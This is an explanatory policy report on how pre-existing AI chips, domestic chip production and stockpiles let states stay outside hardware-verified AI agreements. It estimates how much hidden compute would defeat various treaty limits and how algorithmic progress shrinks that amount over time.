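# How Existing Chips, Domestic Chip Production and Stockpiles Limit Hardware-Based AI Agreements

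## Hardware-based AI commitments and three ways to stay outside them

A hardware-based AI commitment is a state's promise about how it will develop or use artificial intelligence, verified or enforced by devices in or around its computer chips. For example, a state might promise not to train any AI model above a certain size, and the devices would report on what its chips compute or block computations that break the promise. Researchers have proposed such commitments mainly for agreements between rivals, especially the United States and China, because neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its companies' code. However, millions of AI chips without a trusted device already exist, and a state can make or buy more before an agreement starts.

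### What an AI chip is, and why agreements aim at it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. The logic die, a piece of silicon made in a chip factory, or fab, does the computing. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the die hold the model's numbers and deliver them fast enough to keep the die busy. Packaging plants join one or more dies and the memory into a finished chip. Server makers mount several chips in a machine, commonly eight, and data-centre operators link the machines into clusters of many thousands of chips. A state that wants AI chips therefore needs dies, memory and packaging. It can run short of any one of them, and it can stockpile dies or memory separately.

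The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it requires. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is rough because memory and networking also limit what a cluster can do, but it allows quick estimates. For example, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second and finishes a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, while a cluster a tenth the size would take about 290 days.

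Computing capacity, or compute, attracts treaty designers because it is physical and its clusters fill buildings, unlike an algorithm, which can be stolen on a disk. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds that frontier AI development needs many accelerators, which few firms supply. Inside one country, a regulator could ask cloud companies to check how customers use the chips. Rival states may have no intermediary that both would trust to look so closely at their AI programmes, so the idea is to have a device do the checking.

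### Reporting, licensing and blocking

A hardware-enabled mechanism is any feature in or around a chip that reports or restricts who uses the chip, where and how. The simplest kind reports location. Servers at known places send the chip a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the method's practical accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and the method gives no information about a customer who rents the chip from abroad.

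Even so, timed signals may be the best location check available. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of three CSET researchers who compared five families of methods, from video inspections to satellite positioning. They judged only timed signals and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did, though the researchers would keep inspections for follow-up.

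A chip can also report on its workload through attestation. It signs a record of what it ran with a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and an outsider can check the signature. A chip with a renewable licence stops working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically authorises it. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two through new firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip's components, so that auditors would renew the licence only after receiving evidence of permitted use. The most demanding mechanisms store the rules on the chip and block forbidden work by themselves.

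A design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, could do all of this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. Data going to and from the chip would pass through that processor, which could encrypt it, sign statements about it and check the chip's work against a set of rules. Guarantee processors across a cluster could pool their records, so that a developer could prove that a model took less than some number of FLOP without disclosing the exact figure. An attempt to open the enclosure would trigger a circuit that wipes the signing keys and, if the parties wanted it, blows microscopic fuses to ruin the chip. The power to update the rules could rest with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.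 If a guarantee processor missed a regular update, due every three months for example, it would stop its chip from running.

For verification, the enclosure of such a device only has to show afterwards that someone opened it, since other governments impose the penalty, whereas for enforcement it has to disable the chip before an attacker gets past the rules. A state under a verification-only agreement remains physically able to break its word, and Petrie and colleagues rely on transparency and the fear of consequences to deter it. Enforcement on the chip would also constrain actors whom punishment does not deter, such as terrorist groups or powerful states that can resist it. But it would give governments a tool of coercion that they might abuse, so the same researchers want several major states to approve every rule. Neither approach can detect a user's intentions, such as whether someone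 searching software for security holes means to repair them or exploit them.

### What exists in December 2026

Some of the technology for hardware-based commitments is already on sale. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip works on it and includes attestation. Petrie and colleagues noted that, as of April 2025, the feature did not yet cover jobs that run across several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support them.

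Nvidia also has a location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which infers a chip's whereabouts from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and offers it for free. On November 30, 2026, it said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) places the move within a wider push on export controls. Nvidia said the tool covers more than 100,000 chips but gave no starting date or list of models. Voltgrid News, relaying another outlet's account, adds that the attestation behind the tool works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. If so, the tool does not cover the older H100. Its stated purpose is to let customers confirm the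 identity and location of their chips for US government audits, a much narrower task than checking a training run.

More ambitious mechanisms were still prototypes when Petrie and Aarne surveyed them in April 2025. Examples included a device that measures a chip's power draw from outside, and software from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab for producing a credible record of how a model was trained. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding mechanisms inside the chip to all leading designs would take one to four years. It would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for newer chips to make the older generation useless for frontier work, a figure they take from the research institute Epoch AI. The whole process would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer seriously begins. If work started in December 2026, it would end between mid-2030 and late 2034, or later if the growth of computing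 capacity slowed, because old chips would then stay competitive for longer. Their report sets 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment, in order to cover the data centres planned for this decade. Integrated hardware will miss that date, which leaves the quicker options of new firmware and retrofits, meaning devices added to chips already in use.

US law may soon require wider use of some of the simpler mechanisms. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required security mechanisms on high-performance AI chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Its definition of a mechanism, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic site audits.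 This version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive.

The industry's ability to comply is less disputed than its public position suggests. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By July, Congress was moving to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, a step Beijing denounced (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global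 supply chains*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the package needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of December 5, it was not yet law.

Even once enacted, the Act would be a poor substitute for an agreement's own mechanism. Under the committee's wording, it applies only to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It would not cover a chip in a Texas data centre or, apparently, one that reached its foreign site before the rule took effect and stays there. An agreement that bound the United States as well as China would have to cover both kinds of chip.

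### The three routes

A state can stay outside a hardware-based commitment by keeping chips made before the mechanism existed. The installed base is all the AI chips in working order at a given date. When an agreement begins, nearly all of these chips will be unmechanized, meaning that they lack a mechanism the parties trust. A chip under Fleet Intelligence may satisfy the US government but still count as unmechanized to the Chinese government, because an American company wrote the software. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect commercial security designs to fail to earn this trust, since chip companies build them to resist attackers weaker than states and rush them to market. They also expect suspicion of hidden back doors, and cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American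 encryption standards.

A state with its own fabs can also escape the commitments by making chips without the mechanism, secretly at first or openly if it has decided to leave the agreement. FlexHEG rules could bind existing devices through their update process, but Aarne and Petrie concede that nothing comparable would stop a chip-making state from starting an unprotected production line. China could use Huawei's designs and local fabs. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but, as Feldgoise points out in the interview with Tavenner, other countries manufacture them. To make chips without the mechanism, the United States would need domestic fabs or a cooperative ally.

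A state that expects an agreement can also stockpile before signing, when no rule forbids it. It can buy more chips than it needs, or store logic dies and HBM for later assembly. Stored parts are especially hard to verify because a list of finished chips will not include them. Smuggling gives some idea of how large a stock can build up out of official view. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, more than four times the 100,000 that Nvidia gave as a minimum for Fleet Intelligence. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from the cases that investigators caught.

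None of these routes requires anyone to defeat the mechanism, so strengthening it does not close them. Let N be a state's total capacity in H100e, c its coverage (the share under the mechanism or inspection), and f the failure rate (the share of covered capacity on which the state breaks the mechanism). The capacity free for forbidden work is then N(1 − c) + N × c × f. A state with 1,000,000 H100e, 90 percent coverage and a 1 percent failure rate has 100,000 H100e uncovered and 9,000 more from broken devices. A perfect mechanism would remove only the 9,000, and the other 100,000 could still finish the training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

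There are two partial exceptions. First, FlexHEG devices could encrypt the models trained on them so that they run only on approved devices. This would keep those models off unmechanized chips, though a state could still train its own. Second, some promises cover only particular machines. If a government promises that one named data centre will not train military models, training them elsewhere does not break that promise. Aarne and Petrie observe that most policy goals are broader and need some assurance about everyone's compute. They think small amounts will always escape, but that an agreement can tolerate this as long as it governs the most powerful models.

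An assessor would therefore first estimate how much uncovered compute would defeat the agreement's purpose, and how quickly better algorithms lower that threshold. The assessor would then count existing chips, estimate how many the parties can retrofit, declare or destroy under supervision, and check new production and hoarded stock. The commitment binds if the compute that remains uncovered is below the threshold.

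## How much uncovered compute would defeat a commitment

The amount of hidden compute that would defeat a commitment depends on the commitment's goal. Under the strictest limits proposed by researchers, a state could commit a serious breach within a year using fewer than a hundred chips. An agreement that only seeks to preserve a balance of power might still work despite a hidden stock of 100,000. To estimate the threshold in either case, an assessor has to work out what training runs a given number of chips could support and compare them with the runs that produced known models.

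### From chips to training runs

The conversion multiplies four quantities:

training FLOP = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak speed. The share of peak speed they reach in practice is called utilisation. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, so at 40 percent utilisation it performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. At that rate, 10,000 H100e perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, and 500,000 perform about 6 × 10^27.

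These results could be off by a factor of two in either direction. The H100 runs twice as fast in an 8-bit format, at 1,979 trillion operations a second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a developer who trains in 8-bit gets up to twice as much computation from the same chips. But 40 percent utilization may be too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At 20 percent, the 10,000 chips would produce only 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

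An agreement also has to specify which number format defines an H100e. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while the draft treaty discussed below uses 16-bit speed. A chip that speeds up less than the H100 when switching from 16-bit to 8-bit therefore counts for less in Epoch AI's totals than it would under that treaty.

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs of that size every month. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's largest estimate is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 3's successor, Grok 4.

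Figures for 2026 are guesses, because the leading companies no longer publish enough to calculate them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculates, based on Anthropic's overall compute supply, that its Mythos model took around 10^27 FLOP to train. That would fit the long-run trend, in which training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*).

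The table gives the number of H100e that would match each run at 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit.

| Training FLOP | Comparable run | H100e for one year | H100e for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | GPT-4 took more than this | 800 | 3,200 |
| 10^26 | Grok 3 took more than this | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 10^27 | Mythos (speculative) | 80,000 | 320,000 |

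A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e could produce about a quarter of Grok 4's training compute in a year, and one of 500,000 could produce about twelve times as much as Grok 4 used. A government working in secret may be willing to wait a year, but commercial developers are in more of a hurry. xAI's Colossus, the leading cluster in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and a peak speed of 2 × 10^20 16-bit operations a second (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). At 40 percent utilisation, it would need about ten weeks for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

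### Experiments, reinforcement learning and use

The table covers only the final run, which produces the finished model. Before that run, developers test methods at smaller scales, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The shares of FLOP would differ because experiments use chips less efficiently, but companies pay for chips by the hour, so spending is a fair guide to how many chips a project occupies.

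If a hidden project with 10,000 H100e divided its year's compute as OpenAI did, its final run would get about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, in the range of GPT-4. To use as much compute as Grok 4 in a final run, it would need between 180,000 and 420,000 H100e for a year instead of 40,000.

A state that skips the experiments could end up with a weaker model than its rival's, even if it secretly matches the rival's FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the other companies' improved methods.

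Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, adds to the training time. The model has to generate many attempts, and chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of at most 20 percent for this phase, so a cluster needs at least twice as long per FLOP as the table implies.

Even so, a verifier should not assume that this extra need for compute makes a small cluster harmless. A project that copies published methods, or trains on the outputs of a leading model, can skip much of the exploration. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with such copying, though Z.ai's is not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. A state could also run its experiments on covered chips, as small jobs that the agreement permits, and keep its hidden chips for the final run. In that case, the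 table's lower figures apply.

Serving a model to the public also takes compute. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and that year it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving around a billion users (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026)). That is very roughly 1,000 users per chip. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e could not sustain a global business, but it could provide a chatbot for a government's ministries and armed forces. Agents that work for hours on a task would use up the cluster's capacity much faster.

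### Halting frontier training or capping its size

A halt on frontier training is meant to stop anyone from building a model more capable than the best existing ones. If training those models took about 10^27 FLOP, a violator would need at least 80,000 H100e for a year, and probably several times more, because it would have nobody ahead of it to copy. Including research compute at the shares above, the total is between 350,000 and 830,000 H100e.

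But a halt may last much longer than a year. Over four years, 90,000 to 210,000 H100e would do the same work. If the state could run its experiments elsewhere, 20,000 would be enough for the final run. Chips wear out, which limits how long a violator can take, but a halt would also slow the development of the better chips that normally make old ones obsolete. A verifier who wants some margin should therefore worry about hidden stocks of tens of thousands of H100e.

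A cap on the size of training runs is easier to convert into a number of chips. One H100e can perform about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a state that can hide about 8,000 of them could break a cap of 10^26 FLOP within a year. It would need little extra compute for experiments, because even an inefficient run above the cap is a violation. The chips need not be in one building. Pilz and colleagues expect companies short of electricity to spread training runs over several sites, and a violator that can't hide all its chips in one place could try the same. Such a breach might add little danger, because Epoch AI projected that there would already be around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

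The most detailed proposal sets its limits far lower. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction, has drafted a treaty to prevent it. In the draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the parties ban three kinds of activity or subject them to approval:

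| Activity | Limit | Consequence above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval by US and Chinese inspectors |

Scher and colleagues limit training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, though they would rather limit the abilities themselves. Nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and Scher and colleagues consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They therefore chose 10^24 FLOP, a little below the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expect models under the limit to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and they want a buffer in case algorithms improve.

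The limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to restrict large modifications to models that have already been released. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty cannot stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large modifications. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that figure by accident. By overseeing runs above it, the treaty's technical staff would also learn how fast algorithms are improving. Scher and colleagues describe all their numbers as best guesses.

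A small number of hidden chips could exceed these limits. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit, 80 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, and 1,000 would reach it in about a month. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100e unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit training at 50 percent utilisation. They consider two years long enough to make such a training run impractical. At the same rate, though, the cluster would pass the limit on modifying existing models in about ten weeks, which looks like a gap in the draft.

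Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the draft would allow. A government that thinks the danger starts beyond today's frontier could tolerate several hundred times more hidden compute than one that shares MIRI's view. Better verification would not settle that disagreement, which also explains much of the dispute over whether coverage has to be nearly total.

### Safety rules and the balance of power

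Other agreements would let frontier training continue but impose safety rules on the most capable models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. The paper's verification methods target projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A project with 5,000 H100e could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, which is more than enough for a final training run at the scale of the 2023 frontier but far too little for one at the scale of the 2026 frontier.

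If the danger comes from mass use, a violator needs enough hidden chips to train a frontier model and then more to serve it, so a hidden stock of a few thousand H100e should be tolerable. If one group with one untested model could cause a catastrophe, the same stock may be too much, because the violator might not have to train a model from scratch. It could steal a finished model, remove its safeguards with a little extra training and run it on a few servers. A limit on hidden training compute offers hardly any protection against this. Similarly, Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors can confirm that a developer obeyed a technical rule, someone still has to show that the rule addresses the original worry.

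If an agreement is meant to keep a balance of power, how much hidden compute matters depends on its size relative to what each side is allowed. If the United States and China are each allowed 2 million H100e, hiding another 100,000 would give one side a 5 percent advantage, and hiding another million would give it a 50 percent advantage. Scher and colleagues argue that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not from their share of the total, which is right for a halt or a cap but not for this kind of agreement.

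The same hidden stock would also matter more to China than to the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100e. Horinger therefore has roughly 105,000 H100e. A secret site of that size would be a substantial addition for China but a small one for the United States, where OpenAI alone used more than 16 times as much at the end of 2025. It would also be easy to miss in outside estimates, since Epoch AI's 90 percent interval even for Google DeepMind, which operates openly, runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e.

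As a state's declared capacity grows, a hidden stock of chips shrinks relative to it. The world's AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025 (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)). If a state's declared capacity grew at that pace, hidden chips equal to 10 percent of it would equal about 3 percent a year later, unless the state added to them. An agreement that froze both sides' declared capacity would prevent this decline and preserve the cheating state's advantage.

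### The nuclear "significant quantity"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 it contains. The agency uses these figures to decide how large a discrepancy in a state's nuclear accounts its inspections must be able to detect.

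The approach suits nuclear weapons because obtaining the material is the hardest step, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains. Designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them easier to track. Even so, the IAEA's earlier inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite being inspected. A threshold for AI chips would have the same weakness if inspectors applied it only to declared data centres.

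Inspectors might find uncovered AI chips easier to detect than plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium fit in a suitcase, while 80,000 H100s would draw about 120 megawatts, judging by the power use of Colossus. But this would not hold under MIRI's limits, where the amount to detect is 80 H100s, or ten ordinary servers.

The comparison with plutonium fails in more basic ways. A bomb uses up its plutonium, but a chip can do one training run after another, so a threshold for chips has to include time. 10,000 H100e running for eight years can do as much computation as 80,000 running for one. A model also doesn't suddenly become a weapon at a particular amount of compute, and a thief can copy a finished model without owning the chips that trained it. Physics roughly fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year as algorithms improve.

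## How better algorithms lower that amount each year

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of AI capability that a given amount of compute yields. Researchers usually measure it by fixing a score on some test and comparing how much training compute developers needed to reach it in different years. If a score took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in one year and 3 × 10^24 FLOP in the next, efficiency improved threefold. Much of the gain comes from better training data, which is why Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, prefers to call it software progress. Whatever the source of the gain, a state with hidden chips gets more out of them each year without adding any, so a stock that was harmless when an agreement was signed may become dangerous later. The rate of improvement is very uncertain, with recent estimates ranging from about 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year.

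### Estimates from past models

Policy papers most often cite a threefold reduction a year. This figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every 8 months (95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold reduction a year (1.8 to 5.3). The data cover only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The method also assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. With updated data, the interval widens to 1.5- to 64-fold a year.

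One difficulty is that models soon reach full marks on most tests, so few tests span many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

C = k × log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They took k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. But the result is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold, and the third implies twentyfold. The whole range runs from no improvement at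 all to fiftyfold.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a measure closer to practical work. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The growth in that length implies that algorithmic efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year. This includes gains from post-training, the later phase in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant or agent. However, the estimate of how much compute contributes is based on only two model families.

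A violator may only want to catch up with existing models, which is easier than surpassing them. For successive levels of a composite benchmark, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a trend line to the models that had reached each level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and one reader of the full post thought this spread showed that the method is unreliable. The reader added that newer models may be better trained for the benchmarks, but agreed that threefold a year is too low for catching up. MIRI expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

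Some of this speed comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Under a halt, distillation could bring a violator up to the level of the best models that existed when the halt began, but not much further, because there would be no stronger model to copy. A verifier should therefore expect a hidden project to approach that level quickly and then slow down.

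Ho's best guess, counting all training compute, is tenfold a year with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these estimates assume that efficiency improves with time, whatever the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by experiment. They trained small models, removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most innovations gave less than a twofold saving. Together, the tested innovations gave a 7.9-fold saving over the LSTM, the design language models commonly used before the transformer replaced it from 2017. Even with published estimates added for improvements they could not test, the total stayed below 100-fold. The trend that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 implies a 22,000-fold saving over the same years.

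Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the runs got larger. They extrapolate that it reaches 352-fold for a run of about 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, a better rule for balancing model size against training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, the transformer and the balancing rule, whose gains both depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total.

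Ho points out that this extrapolates results from tiny runs across five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might itself change over that range. Still, the result changes what an assessor should expect from a fixed stock of chips. Part of the measured progress came from developers running an idea from 2017 on ever larger clusters. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the apparent gain would have been far smaller if compute had not grown. A hidden stock that cannot grow gets no more of that benefit and improves only through new methods or data.

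Experiments at a fixed scale give lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public training data from the same years, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. The compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy tests fell 1.57-fold a year, with error bars from 1.49 to 1.65. Better data contributed more than better models. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach puts the gain at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size are fixed.

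These low figures are probably too low for a large hidden cluster. In a year, 50,000 H100e could complete a run about 60 million times larger than the largest that Patel and Han tried, and some methods help only in large runs. Their experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning, which they credit with many of the gains of the past two years.

### What a fixed stock gains

If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, after t years N chips can do what N × g^t chips could do at the start. With threefold annual improvement, 50,000 hidden H100e could do after three years what 1.35 million (50,000 × 27) could do at the start. With 1.5-fold improvement, they would match only about 170,000.

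By the same arithmetic, better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a verifier has to find. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, the speculative figure for a frontier model in 2026, would take 80,000 H100e running for a year. The last column of the table shows how many H100e would be enough three years later to train an equally capable model in the same time.

| Yearly improvement | Nearest estimate | 50,000 H100e after three years would match | H100e needed instead of 80,000 |
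|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Patel and Han | 170,000 | 24,000 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 460,000 | 8,600 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1.35 million | 3,000 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 10.8 million | 370 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter | 50 million | 80 |

The lower rows assume that a rate measured in a growing industry would continue for a stock that stays the same size, so they are more a warning than a forecast. Threefold seems a sensible planning figure because it is higher than the experiments at fixed scale suggest, which leaves room for gains from post-training and copying. A designer should still check whether the agreement would work if the improvement were tenfold. Hidden chips also wear out, but a third of them would have to fail every year to cancel a 1.5-fold improvement, and two thirds to cancel a threefold one.

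Running a finished model gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. A hidden cluster could therefore serve more users, or run more agents, each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against using this figure to support the threefold estimate for training, because the two numbers measure different things and agree by coincidence.

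### Whether progress would continue under an agreement

All of these rates come from years in which researchers could publish, hire and buy chips freely. An agreement that restricts compute might also slow their research. To see how much, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and worked out the hardware and FLOP their inventors had used.

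Most of the innovations took very little computing power to develop. The experiments behind the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips of the time. A quarter of the innovations took negligible computing power because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About two thirds used less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and MIRI's draft treaty leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. Barnett, who also worked on that draft, concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

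The true requirements may be higher, because Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. This leaves out failed attempts, many later tests at scale, and everything that closed companies did not publish. The requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a significant number of FLOP, the total FLOP grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median will be around 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. However, researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

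Testing new methods at full size could be a greater obstacle than inventing them. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good in small models but disappoint in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a method may also look useless in small runs and help only in large ones, in which case researchers confined to small clusters would never find it. If testing is the greater obstacle, limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

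That would hold back a state with a few hundred hidden chips much more than one with tens of thousands. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit precision, 50,000 H100e could complete a test run of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. The tests would take time away from the final run, but a hidden stock big enough to threaten a halt could also check new methods.

### AI systems doing AI research

An agreement might also slow progress by keeping researchers away from forbidden work, but AI systems increasingly do some of that work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI interprets this as a sign of help from AI, but the evidence is indirect because contributors can write more code without finding better training methods.

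Improving training data may be easier to automate. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could have made many past improvements in data just by trying variants and measuring the results. If most progress in pre-training comes from data, as Patel and Han's experiment suggests, pre-training could improve much faster.

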